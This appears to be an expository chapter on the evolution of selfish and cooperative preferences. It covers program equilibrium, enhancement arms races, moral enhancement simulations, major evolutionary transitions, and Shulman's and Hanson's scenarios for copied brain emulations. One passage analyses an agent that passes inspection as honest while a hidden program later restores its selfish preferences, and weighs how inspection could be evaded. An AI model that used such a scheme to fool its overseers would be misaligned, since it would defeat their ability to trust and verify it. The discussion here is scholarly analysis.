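An altruist who gave a weight of *k* to the partner's payoff would help in the donation game under the same condition, but the two types can behave very differently in other games. Alger and Weibull credit Ariel Rubinstein with an example, adapted here to two people in a boat. One must steer and the other must row, or neither gets anything. The one who steers gets 2 and the one who rows gets 1. In a country where everybody insists on steering, a visiting egoist rows, because 1 is better than nothing, and so does a complete altruist. A visitor with *k* = 1 looks for the rule that would be best if both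 followed it, and so tosses a coin to choose a job. The locals would rather meet the egoist, because they get 2 with the egoist and average 1 with this visitor.

### When pure selfishness remains stable

Alger and Weibull's survey concludes that selection favours selfish preferences when they are private and the population is so large and well mixed that rare types almost never meet their own kind. Selfishness can also survive where assortment is positive, in cases such as these:

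- The agent's payoff depends only on its own choice, as when it picks the warmest coat.
- One partner's gain always equals the other's loss. Only the extreme case of *k* = 1 behaves differently there.
- Assortment is too low to change what anyone does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, agents with the stable *k* defect just as egoists do if assortment is below one quarter.

In the last case, selection does not protect egoists either, because it cannot separate types that behave alike. It may also fail to separate agents with different final goals if they all expand first.

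A society of independent individuals who trade with strangers across a vast market comes close to the conditions under which egoism is safest, but it may have more assortment than it appears to. Alger and Weibull imagine business schools with classes of 100, whose graduates choose a classmate as their business partner half of the time. If a teacher's new ideas about ethics influence 40 students in one class, each of those students has about a 20% chance of a partner who was influenced too, even though nobody looks for one. Assortment is then about 0.2. Clones who deal only with one another have an assortment of 1, so they would help whenever *b* exceeds *c*.

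Morality that evolves in this way can be limited to some partners or settings. If agents can see which group a partner belongs to, the theorem applies to each pairing of groups separately. In Alger and Weibull's example, agents then have a positive degree of morality towards members of their own group and none towards outsiders. The same person can also be moral at home and selfish in the market.

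In a very small population, assortment is negative, because a lone mutant can never meet its own type. Suppose four agents pair off at random, and one of them gives up 1 unit to make its partner lose *h*. Each of the others has a one in three chance of being that partner, so it loses *h* ÷ 3 on average. If *h* is more than 3, the spiteful agent loses less than the others on average, although everybody is poorer. A world of a few very large agents could therefore select for agents that care more about beating their rivals than about their own welfare.

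### Minds that others can read

Software minds might let others inspect them before a deal. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version of this that computer scientists call program equilibrium. Ao and Wu explain that each player submits a program that can read the other's before it acts. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each earns a payoff of 3 in a single encounter. A player who submits anything else against it gets at most 1.

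Neither player needs a conscience to cooperate this way. An egoist who can display a binding program is as trustworthy as an honest person, so minds that others can read could remove the advantage Frank attributed to honesty. The outcome can also be unfair, because programs can support any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could guarantee itself. With the payoffs above, that includes about 4.33 for one player and 1 for the other. Cooperation that requires identical programs is also fragile, since one altered line would end it. Ao and Wu cite 2025 work by Cooper and colleagues in which programs simulate each other instead of comparing their text.

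Ao and Wu study a commitment device that binds only one side. A user can send an AI agent that can only cooperate, and the partner can see this but remains free to defect. They point out that the same reasoning applies to any visible, one-sided commitment. Their population contains egoists and conditional cooperators. The conditional cooperators prefer mutual cooperation to cheating but defect if they expect defection.

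In our own example, payoffs are the usual ones, except that conditional cooperators value mutual cooperation at 6 instead of 3. Without the device, they cooperate only if at least half of their partners will. If they make up 40% of the population, everyone defects and earns 1, so selection doesn't act against them. With the device, 28% of the population bind themselves. Conditional cooperators then average about 1.3 in material payoff and egoists about 2.1, because egoists exploit those who are bound. Both groups gain on average, but egoists gain more and spread. Conditional cooperators decline to one sixth of the population, at which point nobody uses the device and everyone defects again. Moral enhancement that made some people cooperative and left others free to exploit them might have a similar effect.

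The outcome can change if agents can refuse to deal with each other. In one equilibrium that Ao and Wu found, both types bind themselves and refuse anyone who has not. Both types then earn the same, so selection against conditional cooperators stops. In other equilibria, egoists keep their advantage even when refusal is possible.

### Free choice of partners

In an August 2026 version of their paper, Wang and Wu let agents leave a partner whenever two of them can find a better arrangement together. Pure egoists can fail here because they may be stuck in an arrangement that produces less than the pair could. Agents who care only about the pair's total can fail because they accept too small a share of it.

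Two kinds of preference do well if everyone can see them. Agents of one kind insist on the highest total payoff for the pair and, as long as that is secure, want as much of it as possible for themselves. Agents of the other kind, which Wang and Wu call "parochial efficient", value only dealings with their own type, and in those dealings they want the highest total payoff.

When preferences are hidden, only the parochial type keeps its advantage. An agent dissatisfied with its share may hesitate to leave a partner who still gives it something, because whoever accepts its offer could be a different type and treat it worse. A parochial agent attaches no value to a partner of another type, so it has nothing to lose by leaving. Parochial agents therefore end up together, and no other type earns more on average. Wang and Wu assume that finding a new partner is easy, and they study the outcome of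 the sorting rather than how long it takes, but the result suggests that free association among egoists could end in closed groups whose members are generous only to each other.

Other recent work also finds a role for loyalty to one's own kind. Wang and Wu report a 2026 result by Avataneo that selection favours treating everyone alike when partners are unlikely to meet again, and favouring particular groups when they probably will. Very long lives might therefore encourage favouritism, if they make repeated dealings more common. Ao and Wu mention two 2026 papers on institutions that lead people to sort themselves into groups by preference, even though nobody can observe those preferences.

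### Preferences that change after the deal

Frank's argument depends on people being unable to switch their conscience on and off. An egoist who could edit his own preferences and let others inspect them would have a selfish reason to become honest, because partners would then cooperate with him and he would earn 3 instead of 1. If the edit were permanent, a population of far-sighted egoists might voluntarily give up egoism.

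An egoist would do even better to be honest only until his partner had cooperated, and then take the payoff of 5. Once honest, he wouldn't want to change back, but he could arrange beforehand for a hidden program to restore his old preferences. Anyone who inspected his mind during the negotiations would find him sincere, so inspectors would also have to examine everything that could later alter his mind. If a share *e* of apparently honest partners change back, cooperating with them brings 3(1 − *e*) on average, which is less than the 1 from refusing when *e* exceeds two thirds.

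Ao and Wu come close to this problem when they let their device fail occasionally, which allows a bound user to defect. Rare failures make the device more attractive because partners still cooperate with its users. Conditional cooperators then keep using it when they are scarcer than before, so selection can reduce their numbers further.

Bostrom proposed safety pacts to keep an agent's values stable. Such a pact could also hold the agent to a bargain, if its partners had the right to undo any change to its values made before it had done its part. The agent would then have to trust those partners not to make other changes while they had access to its mind.

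## Futures of individual enhancement and status competition

Many transhumanists hope that people will one day be able to change their bodies, talents, lifespans and preferences, with no authority planning the result. Such a society would give self-interested agents more freedom and power than any society has so far. How well it would work depends on what people choose to improve, because some improvements benefit a person only by raising their position relative to others.

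### Power in individual hands

The philosopher Max More co-founded the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, and the extropians who gathered around it combined transhumanism with libertarian politics. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More uses "morphological freedom" to mean the freedom to take whatever physical form one likes. His 1992 principles call for more "personal power" and for removing social as well as natural limits.

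Bell and Taillandier (2024) report in *Cosmos-Politanism* that most extropians preferred anarcho-capitalism, in which private firms provide money, police and defence, and contracts protect property, while some accepted a minimal state that issued money and ran a police force. Some proposed communities in international waters until people could settle in space. Max More held that economic success reflected moral superiority and that a concern for equality did not justify interfering with individual rights. Bostrom (2005) recounts in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that More later moved away from libertarianism and replaced his principle of "spontaneous order" with one of "open society".

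Extropians did not have to be egoists. More's principle of self-direction includes respect for others, and someone completely free to change themselves could choose to become kinder. But an anarcho-capitalist society would have little except contracts, markets and reputation to restrain any egoists.

Liberal eugenics is a milder version of the same individualism. Desmond's *Future Human Success* (2023) describes it as the view that the state should neither alter people's traits nor stop them from enhancing themselves, as long as they harm nobody else. This distinguishes it from twentieth-century state programmes, under which American authorities forcibly sterilised some 64,000 people, according to Bostrom.

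Other transhumanists want strong collective institutions. In the 1920s the British scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal hoped for socialism and a world government run by experts. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was the first head of UNESCO and put his hopes in international organisations. More recently, the sociologist James Hughes has argued for a "democratic transhumanism" in which governments check that enhancements are safe and make them available to everyone. Bostrom would have the state subsidise beneficial enhancements and outlaw harmful ones.

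Bell and Taillandier find that libertarian transhumanists expected enhanced reason to make individuals more cooperative, leaving little need for political institutions. There is reason to doubt this, because an egoist of any intelligence does better by defecting in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and a smarter egoist may be better at evading contracts as well as writing them.

### Why private gains can cancel out

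Desmond argues that techno-libertarian success, the ideal of maximal individual choice through enhancement technology, is neither desirable nor likely to be sustainable. People largely choose enhancements that will raise their status, but status is relative, so one person can rise only if another falls. If everyone enhances, the gains in status cancel out, but the drawbacks of enhancement remain.

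His main example is growth hormone for children who are short but healthy. The US Food and Drug Administration allows the treatment for children at least 2.25 standard deviations below average height, which is about 1.2% of children if heights are normally distributed. If every child grew ten centimetres taller, the cutoff would rise with the average, and about 1.2% would still fall below it.

To put invented figures on the problem, suppose two equally tall children will compete for something worth 10, such as a good job. The taller one gets it, and if they are the same height, each has an even chance. Treatment costs a family 3 and adds the same height to either child. A family's expected payoffs are these:

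| | The other family declines | The other family treats |
|---|---|---|
| **Family declines** | 5 | 0 |
| **Family treats** | 7 | 2 |

Each family gets 2 more by treating its child than by not treating, whatever the other family does, so both treat. The children are then equally tall, with the same chances as before, but each family has lost 3. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Desmond adds that more choice of this kind can reduce freedom, because parents who can choose their child's height can no longer easily ignore it.

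Libertarians could answer that families are free to sign a contract against treatment, a possibility Desmond does not discuss. Suppose a group of families signs one while everyone else treats their children. Members get 5 in contests with each other and 0 in contests with outsiders. If more than 40% of their contests are with each other, they average more than the 2 they would get by treating. Each family would still gain by treating its child in secret, so the group would need inspections and penalties. In a large market where members mostly compete with outsiders, the contract would fail even if every member kept to it.

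The cost of enhancement can also recur. Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, warns of an "enhanced rat race" in which each generation of enhanced people risks losing out to the next. If the best enhancement available at birth improved by 5% a year, children born ten years later would have enhancements about 63% better. People who did not age would have to compete with people whose enhancements were centuries newer. They might keep up if they could upgrade themselves, but they would have to go on paying for upgrades to keep their position.

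How much of this applies to enhancement in general depends on how often status is the motive. Desmond suggests that status strongly influences many and "perhaps all" decisions to enhance. He cites a study of elite athletes whose reasons for doping included respect, popularity, "hero status" and money. He also points to students who take drugs such as Ritalin, and doubts they would do so if their results mattered less for their careers. These examples don't support so broad a claim, because athletes and students are already competing for a limited number of prizes. Their motives are poor evidence of why people would want to cure ageing.

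Desmond's argument also gives better reason to think that status competition is undesirable than that it threatens a society's survival. The two families in the table are worse off, but a society could go on like this indefinitely if it could afford the treatment. He cites a finding that habitat destruction correlates with economic inequality within countries, but this does not show that status competition causes the destruction. The danger to survival is greater when a contest uses up something everybody needs, or when the enhancement is also a weapon. Diminishing returns do little to restrain such a contest, because a person who wants to be ahead of everyone else has a reason to continue as long as rivals do.

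### Enhancements that help everyone

*The Ethics of Genetic Enhancement* contrasts height with a healthy heart. Height is a positional good, meaning its value to one person depends on how tall everyone else is. A healthy heart is just as useful when everyone else has one.

Many enhancements both benefit a person directly and improve their position relative to others. Let *a* be the benefit that a person would get even if everyone had the enhancement, *p* the benefit of the improved position, and *c* the cost. A self-interested person buys the enhancement if *a* + *p* exceeds *c*. If everyone buys it, the positional gains cancel out, and each person is better off only if *a* exceeds *c*. Competition therefore wastes resources when *c* is between *a* and *a* + *p*.

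In the growth hormone example, *a* is 0, *p* is 5 and *c* is 3, so people buy it and everyone ends up 3 worse off. If a drug that improves memory has the same cost and positional benefit but also makes daily life better by 4, everyone who takes it ends up 1 better off, even though nobody's rank changes. Desmond's argument applies to growth hormone but not to the memory drug. Bostrom draws the same distinction when he says we should promote enhancements with intrinsic or shared benefits, but not those with only positional benefits.

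Some enhancements also benefit people who do not have them. Bostrom's example is a better immune system, which presumably helps others because the person who has it passes on fewer infections. Self-interested people may buy too little of such an enhancement because they ignore its benefit to others. The problem is then underprovision of a public good rather than an arms race.

Status contests can be useful in the same way. Suppose the two competitors in the table are scientists, the 10 is a prize, and the 3 is the extra effort each makes to compete. If each scientist's extra effort also leads to a discovery worth 2 to each of them, each ends up with 6 when both compete, rather than the 5 each gets when neither does. The rest of society may gain much more. A society of status seekers could therefore do well if it awarded status for useful things.

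### Could technology remove harmful contests?

Desmond considers two ways techno-libertarianism could still succeed. One is to use technology to make high-status people care more about others. Anthropologists distinguish dominance, which comes from being able to win a fight, from prestige, which comes from competence or excellence. People compete for prestige partly by serving their group, so an enhancement that strengthened this tendency could make status contests more useful.

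Desmond replies that somebody would have to decide which contests are good. Silencing a speaker in a public debate could protect people from hate speech, or it could help a powerful person get rid of a challenger. Telling the difference would require guardians who understand ethics and society well enough, and someone would have to oversee them. The guardians would also overrule other people's choices about their own lives, which libertarians set out to prevent.

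This reply works against compulsory enhancement, but people might also choose to become more concerned for others without a guardian telling them to. An egoist whose partners can see what he wants may have a selfish reason to become trustworthy, as in Frank's argument about conscience. But the people who profit most from dominance would have the least reason to volunteer.

The other proposed solution is to abolish competition for status, either by making everything abundant or by suppressing the desire for status with drugs. Desmond replies that status hierarchies settle who gets what without a fight, as a pecking order does among hens. He argues that even if technology supplied good houses and interesting work for everyone, people would still disagree about what to do together, so the power to decide would remain scarce.

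He supports this reply with a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. In what Desmond calls a "very rough" formulation, three or more people choosing among three options can avoid an impasse only if one person's preferences weigh more than the others'. Arrow's actual result is narrower and concerns rules that turn any combination of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. If the group ranks one option above another whenever all its members do, and its ranking of any two options depends only on how members rank those two, then the group ranking must always follow the same member's strict preferences, whatever the others want.

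Arrow's theorem does not show that groups need leaders or that people must compete to lead them. Suppose Ann ranks three options A, B, C from best to worst, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cara ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting produces no consistent ranking. They can still reach a decision by drawing lots or taking turns to choose, and then nobody's preferences weigh more than anybody else's overall. A points system doesn't require a dictator either, although the group's ranking of two options may then change when someone changes their mind about a third.

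Desmond's point holds without the theorem, since people with different preferences will always have to make some decisions together. They might compete to influence a vote even if they had no leaders to elect. How much they have to decide together depends partly on how easily they can separate, which is why extropians put so much hope in the sea and in space. But agents who share a planet cannot avoid joint decisions about its climate or its defence.

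Competition for influence exists in every large society today, so its persistence does not imply collapse. Desmond concludes that we should judge human success partly by how communities work, for example by whether high status goes to those who benefit the group most.

### The case for moral enhancement

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that people need moral enhancement, an improvement in their moral dispositions, because technology has made individual wrongdoers so dangerous. As Sandberg and Fabiano (2017) summarize their view in *Moral Enhancement*, humans cooperate poorly in very large groups spread across countries, while more and more individuals are gaining the power to destroy humanity. Tom Douglas has defended voluntary moral enhancement on the ground that other people should benefit when someone acquires better motives, which would answer the common objection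 that an enhancement gives one person an advantage at others' expense.

Moral enhancement might not reach the most dangerous people, though. In the earlier example of a million agents, each with a one-in-a-billion chance per year of destroying their society, the society had about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years. If moral enhancement made every agent ten times safer, this would rise to about 90%. But if 1% of the agents accounted for 90% of the danger, and they alone refused enhancement, it would rise only to about 40%. Compulsory enhancement would address this but bring back Desmond's problem of who decides.

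Many critics think the problems are political and that changing individuals would do little to solve them. Allen Buchanan and Rachell Powell, for example, emphasise policy and education, because people's moral behaviour is highly adaptable. Persson and Savulescu have since described biomedical enhancement as one approach alongside social, legal and institutional ones. Masahiro Morioka and John Shook worry that people who became less aggressive and more cooperative would be easier to dominate.

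The evidence that drugs could change moral dispositions is limited. Sandberg and Fabiano cite studies in which people with depleted serotonin were more likely to keep overharvesting a common resource, and others that link the hormone oxytocin to trust and generosity. They are unsure whether anyone could radically change moral dispositions in the near future.

### When agents choose how much to care

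Sandberg and Fabiano built a computer simulation to find out what might happen if people could freely choose how much they care about others. Each agent has two weights, one for its own payoff and one for its partner's, and

satisfaction = own weight × own payoff + other weight × partner's payoff.

An individualist gives weight only to its own payoff, an altruist only to its partner's, and a prosocial agent gives both the same positive weight. A competitive agent wants a high payoff for itself and a low one for its partner, while a sadomasochistic agent wants low payoffs for both. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a prosocial agent with weights of one half gets a satisfaction of 3 from mutual cooperation, 2.5 when one player exploits the other, and 1 from mutual defection. It therefore prefers to cooperate whatever its partner does.

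The standard simulation had 100 agents and ran for 5,000 rounds. In each round, every agent played ten games with randomly chosen partners. Most runs used games with random payoffs, while others used classic games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and the stag hunt. The agents knew each other's preferences and chose equilibrium strategies, meaning that neither player could gain by switching alone. Afterwards, agents compared themselves with others and moved their weights part of the way towards those of someone more successful:

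new weights = (1 − *r*) × old weights + *r* × the other agent's weights,

where *r* is the rate of imitation. There was also a 1% chance that an agent's weights would change at random.

In the random games, the population became either prosocial or sadomasochistic. Partners of either type can satisfy each other because they agree on whether high payoffs (for prosocial agents) or low payoffs (for sadomasochistic agents) are good. Competitive agents cannot, since each wants the other to do badly.

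Low payoffs should also make it harder to survive, so Sandberg and Fabiano added a poverty threshold to their simulation. It removed agents whose own payoffs were too low, however satisfied they were, and replaced each with an agent that had typical human preferences. When it removed the bottom 5%, the sadomasochistic state almost always became unstable and the prosocial state remained. With a threshold near 1%, the population was a fluctuating mixture of prosocial and sadistic agents. Results were similar when copies of random agents replaced the removed ones, so the prosocial outcome does not depend on continually adding agents with typical human preferences.

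This dependence on poverty is a problem for an optimistic view of the future. Sandberg and Fabiano think the realistic threshold is below 5%, and quite possibly below 1%, since few people in rich countries die of poverty. A society with abundant wealth and very long lives might have an even lower threshold. When agents could change only how prosocial or individualistic they were, the prosocial state was much more secure, even with very low thresholds. Enforcing that limit would mean keeping other modifications off the market.

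In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population alternated between mostly cooperating and mostly defecting. Prosocial agents could invade uncooperative populations, and individualists could exploit cooperative ones. Behaviour changed quickly once there were enough credible cooperators. Average satisfaction sometimes fell during a change to cooperation, because agents adapted to defection were unhappy even as their payoffs rose.

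Sandberg and Fabiano also considered a single agent that thinks ahead. Among people with typical human preferences, an individualist can expect to do better for itself by becoming more prosocial, because it will reach more outcomes that benefit both sides. An altruist also does better by its own standard if it starts to care about itself, while a prosocial agent has no reason to change. Rational egoists might therefore choose to stop being egoists without evolution or a government forcing them to.

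That result depends on agents being able to see what others want, because selection tends to favour selfishness when preferences are hidden. The simulation also leaves out memory and reputation, which might help cooperators.

The model suggests a solution for growth hormone that Desmond does not consider. By declining treatment, a family gives up 2 and spares the other family a loss of 5. Parents who value the other family's payoff at 40% or more of their own will decline, whatever the other family does. Nobody has to ban the treatment or abolish the desire for status. But few parents care this much about strangers' children, and those who changed their own preferences to do so would put their children at a disadvantage until enough others had done the same.

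Sandberg and Fabiano's simulation leaves out competition between groups, which could cause further problems. They cite a model by Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis in which cooperation within groups evolved only together with hostility to outsiders. Sandberg and Fabiano take this to mean that a population that was kind to everyone would lose whenever it met people who were generous to each other and hostile to the rest. If so, moral enhancement could end rivalry between individuals and still leave them vulnerable to a more cohesive group.

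## How individuals merge into larger ones, from cells to copied minds

Cohesive groups can go beyond favouring their own members and become larger individuals. The cells of a human body descend from organisms that lived and reproduced alone, yet nearly all of them now work for the body and die with it. Biologists call this a major transition, in which units that once reproduced independently come to reproduce only as parts of a larger unit. If people or software minds went through such a transition, self-interested individuals might vanish without being outcompeted, because they would have become parts of a larger individual.

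John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight major transitions in evolution in 1995. Many biologists now focus on those that produced a new kind of individual. *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants* (2024) gives four uncontroversial cases: the first cells, cells with a nucleus, multicellular organisms, and insect colonies with a worker caste.

### How cells became bodies

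*Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (Bourke, 2023) divides a transition into three overlapping stages. Independent units form a group, something keeps the group stable, and the group becomes more complex until it functions as an individual.

An animal's body usually forms when a fertilised egg divides and the new cells stay together. Apart from new mutations, the cells are genetically identical, so the relatedness between any two of them is 1. By Hamilton's rule, a gene that makes a cell give up its own reproduction can then spread if the other cells gain more than that cell loses.

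Mutation threatens this arrangement, because a mutant cell that divides too fast can outcompete the rest. As Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022) explain in *Multicellularity in animals*, starting each generation from a single cell limits the damage. Suppose 10% of the cells in each of ten bodies carry such a mutation, and each body leaves one offspring, grown from a randomly chosen cell. On average, one of the ten offspring will consist entirely of mutants and the other nine will have none. The mutants then have no normal cells to exploit, and their body must compete with nine healthy ones. In terms of the Price equation, the single-cell stage turns variation within bodies into variation between them.

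Early in development, many animals also set aside the cells that will become eggs or sperm, so a mutation in any other cell dies with the body. This division of labour probably began because it was productive. In the volvocine algae, a cell cannot swim and reproduce at the same time for long. Every cell of *Gonium* must switch between the two tasks, which limits the size of the group. *Volvox* has some cells for swimming and others for reproduction, so it can do both at once and grow larger. Once most cells can pass on their genes only by helping the reproductive ones, selection acts mainly on whole bodies.

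The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* has not completed this transition. Its cells live separately but sometimes gather to build a stalk that helps spores disperse. The stalk cells leave no descendants. In nature, the average relatedness among the gathered cells is 0.98, which is high enough for this sacrifice to evolve. Even so, some lineages form more than their share of the spores. Howe and colleagues report that complex bodies with several kinds of sterile cell have evolved only in groups that grew by cell division.

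### How families became colonies

Colonies of ants, bees, wasps and termites evolved from families. If a queen has only one mate in her life, a worker's relatedness to her siblings averages one half, the same as her relatedness to her own offspring. A worker who can raise even slightly more siblings than offspring therefore passes on more of her genes by staying home.

Siblings still have reasons to fight over who reproduces. If one worker mates and takes the queen's place, her sisters raise nieces and nephews, who are related to them by a quarter or three eighths instead of a half. Cells in a clone have no such conflict, because each is equally related to every possible descendant.

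In ants, bees and wasps, unmated workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. In some species, workers stop each other from doing this, a behaviour biologists call policing. Bourke suggests that policing made colonies more productive, so they grew. In a larger colony, each worker had less chance of becoming queen and less reason to keep the ability to do so. Workers could then evolve into more specialised castes, which raised productivity again.

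Jacobus Boomsma argues instead that policing came after permanent worker castes. In his account, these castes evolved only where a founding pair had committed to each other for life, which left no conflict to suppress at that point. Bourke doubts that such families were always closed to outside mates. The dispute matters for societies of unrelated people because, if Boomsma is right, policing can do little to create unity, though it can protect unity that kinship has created.

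Unrelated organisms have merged, however. Cells with a nucleus arose when one simple cell engulfed another of a different kind. The engulfed cell came to reproduce only with its host. Offspring now usually inherit its descendants from one parent, which keeps rival lines from competing inside the same cell. Unrelated self-interested agents could in principle merge too, if they lost every means of reproducing separately.

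### Cancer

Even a body sometimes fails to suppress cheating among its cells. As it grows, its cells divide and accumulate mutations, some of which remove the controls on growth. Aktipis (2015), in *Principles of cooperation across systems*, describes five ways cancer cells cheat. They multiply without restraint, fail to die when they should, stop doing their own jobs, take too many resources and damage the surroundings that all cells need.

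Howe and colleagues point out that cancer cells differ from most cheats because they usually die with their host. A tumour has only its host's lifetime to adapt, while bodies have evolved defences over many generations. Some cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams have escaped this limit by spreading from one animal to another, and they show adaptations for avoiding their hosts' defences.

The same difference would apply to a group of people or software minds. A defector that can live in only one group cannot outlast it, but one that can move to another group, or send a copy there, can improve its methods with each move. The stability of living bodies may also give too hopeful a picture because, as Bourke notes, we would not see lineages that internal conflict had driven extinct.

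### The claim that societies are next

John Stewart (2019), in *The Trajectory of Evolution and Its Implications for Humanity*, argues that selection drives life towards ever larger cooperative units. Molecules formed cells, cells formed bodies, and animals formed societies. Among humans, family groups joined into bands, bands into tribes, tribes into kingdoms and city-states, and these into nations. He expects the next unit to cover the whole planet, and later ones to cover galaxies.

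Larger units can divide labour and command more resources, but free riding would normally prevent them from forming. Stewart's solution is "management", meaning any process that can reward cooperators and suppress free riders. Governments manage citizens by funding defence and punishing theft, and companies manage employees by paying those who perform and firing the rest. Management can also be internal, as when inherited tendencies make insect workers police each other. A well-managed member gains or loses according to its effect on the group, so it cooperates out of self-interest. Competition between groups then favours managers whose interests match those of the group.

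In *The Next Major Transition*, Peter Corning also describes a global superorganism as the next step, but he argues that people urgently need to build it. He takes three conditions from the biologists Toby Kiers and Stuart West: the members' interests must align, they must depend on each other, and something must curb cheating and internal competition. Corning thinks humanity is not even close to meeting all three.

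He proposes that societies guarantee everyone's basic needs, that companies serve everyone they affect and not only their shareholders, and that governments act as trustees for present and future citizens. He thinks no society can last long on altruism, so in return people would contribute according to their ability.

Neither proposal requires people to stop pursuing their own interests, so either planetary society could consist largely of self-interested agents. Stewart's manager resembles the hired enforcer who fines free riders, but on a planetary scale, and Corning's citizens would still have their own careers and children.

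### Testing the claim

A trend towards complexity does not by itself show that selection favours complexity. Stephen Jay Gould argued that life began about as simple as it could be, so random change would raise both average and maximum complexity. In a simple model of this, every lineage starts with a complexity score of 1, the minimum. At each step the score goes up or down by 1 with equal probability, except that a lineage at 1 that would go down stays at 1. After 100 steps, the average score is about 8.5, although nothing has favoured higher scores. Stewart accepts that no force has been shown to drive complexity in general, but he thinks management drives cooperation.

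Past mergers of individuals into larger ones give little reason to expect another. Multicellularity has evolved at least 25 times, but mostly as loose groups whose cells can still live and reproduce alone. Only a few lineages, such as animals, plants, fungi and some algae, have evolved bodies whose cells can't live and reproduce on their own. Bacteria have remained successful for billions of years, though most of their lineages have never merged into anything larger.

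Stewart replies that some bacteria did become part of larger cells, and that others lacked a form of management whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. For example, cells that have to stay in contact to manage each other could not fit between soil particles. He adds that humans are bringing more and more of the remaining species under management. The soil example is plausible, but this kind of explanation can account for any lineage that fails to merge. To test it, we would have to predict which lineages could develop workable management. Managing a species also differs from merging with it, since wheat and the farmers who grow it still reproduce separately.

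Human societies were on the original list of eight, but they fail the central criterion. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025) explains that a human society does not consist of once independent individuals that have become integrated into a larger one. According to *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* (2026), selection no longer acts on the parts individually once a transition is complete. Citizens still have children at different rates, move abroad, and often survive the collapse of their state. In the New Guinea wars described earlier, survivors joined other groups. Language did change how people pass on information, but *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) distinguishes such changes from the emergence of a new unit of selection.

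Stewart also concedes that his mechanism does not extend to the planetary level, where it faces the population structure problem that Waring and colleagues raised. He concludes that people must build a global society deliberately, and accepts that civilisation might end before they do. He wants constraints to keep the global manager from exploiting people, but selection would not produce them without rival organisations.

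### Shulman's argument about copied minds

Software minds could remove the main obstacle to people merging into larger individuals, which is that people reproduce separately. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of brain emulations whose members willingly die for the group's aims.

Shulman's argument begins with productivity. People work best when they are rested and interested, and they cannot work while asleep. An emulation's owner or lineage could save its state at its best moment, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards to free the hardware for another fresh one. He thinks this could multiply output several times on tasks that take less than an hour or so. Longer jobs would need new saved states along the way, once a copy had learned what the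 job required. The method depends on enormous numbers of copies accepting deletion, whereas self-concerned emulations would try to escape.

Deletion also lets a lineage run many experiments without having to support the failed copies. It could teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the best performer as the template for the next round, and delete the others. It could test changes to the emulation software in the same way, although most changes would probably leave the copy impaired or mentally ill. If each round raised output by 2%, 50 rounds would multiply it by about 2.7. Some improvements might work only on the original mind they were developed for, which would increase that lineage's lead over others.

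Testing can make copies trustworthy as well as productive. A lineage could put copies of a saved state through psychological tests and staged temptations, and inspect their software directly. Every later copy from that state would start with the same motives. Copies could cooperate without contracts or courts because each would know what the others wanted.

This trust has commercial value. Suppose a lineage develops an exceptionally good engineer. If each copy multiplied for its own benefit, competition among the copies would soon push their wages down to the cost of running them, and nobody would recover the money spent on development. Loyal copies would hold back from multiplying, even where patents and copyright could not be enforced.

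Shulman then argues that these advantages would decide who survives. If an emulation's wages exceed the rent of the hardware it runs on, people will make more copies until competition makes wages and rent equal. If each emulation earns 100 a day and pays all of it in rent, a lineage whose members earn 110 on the same hardware can offer a rent of 105. Anyone who still earns 100 and has no other income can then no longer afford the hardware they need to exist. A modest lead in productivity would thus be enough to displace self-concerned workers, but self-concerned owners of hardware would profit from the higher rents for as long as others respected their property.

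A country could prohibit these practices, but Shulman points out that economies of emulations might double every few weeks or less. A country that allowed superorganisms could soon outgrow the others, which would have to copy its policy or risk domination. He concludes that superorganisms would probably predominate unless a singleton controlled the competition.

### Hamilton's rule for copies and siblings

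Suppose a tired emulation produces 60 units a day, and a fresh one on the same hardware would produce more. Each emulation uses its output to make further copies of itself. If the tired one accepts deletion, it gives up *c* = 60, and its replacement gains *b*. Selection favours acceptance if *rb* exceeds 60. The replacement could be a copy, with a relatedness of 1, or an emulation of the original person's full sibling, with a relatedness of one half:

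| Replacement's output | *rb* for a copy | *rb* for a sibling | Who should accept deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | 35 | Copy only |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | Copy only |
| 150 | 150 | 75 | Both |

Copies should accept any replacement that is even slightly better, while siblings should accept only one that is more than twice as good. Copies, like the cells of a clone, also have no genetic reason to fight over which of them reproduces.

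The rule applies only if a disposition to accept deletion passes from one copy to the next. It predicts which dispositions would spread but does not guarantee that any particular copy will have them.

### Hanson's copy clans

Robin Hanson describes a less complete merger in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, where "em" is short for emulation. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports that he expects most ems to be copies of perhaps 1,000 or fewer original people. The copies of one person form a clan, which may have billions of members. Employers copy successful teams whole. Ems also often split off short-lived copies called spurs, which may finish a task in a couple of subjective hours and then end, though some might instead retire to a slower life on cheap hardware.

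Clan members live mostly among near-copies of themselves and are more conformist and communal than people in today's rich countries. But Hanson doubts that clans would take over the whole economy. Relatives cooperate well, but industrial societies still weakened family clans because a modern economy needs people to change jobs, move to cities and deal fairly with strangers. Hanson expects firms and cities of ems to guard against clan favouritism for the same reason, and to avoid relying too much on any one clan.

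His comparison identifies a disadvantage of hiring only one's own kind, since the best engineer may come from a different original than the best negotiator. Shulman's lineages might overcome this by training their copies for different trades, though one mind may not have the aptitude for all of them. The history of family clans is also an imperfect guide to copies, because cousins have conflicts of interest that identical copies lack. A firm might well hire several lineages, each completely loyal to itself, so that the copies merge within each lineage but the firm does not become a single individual.

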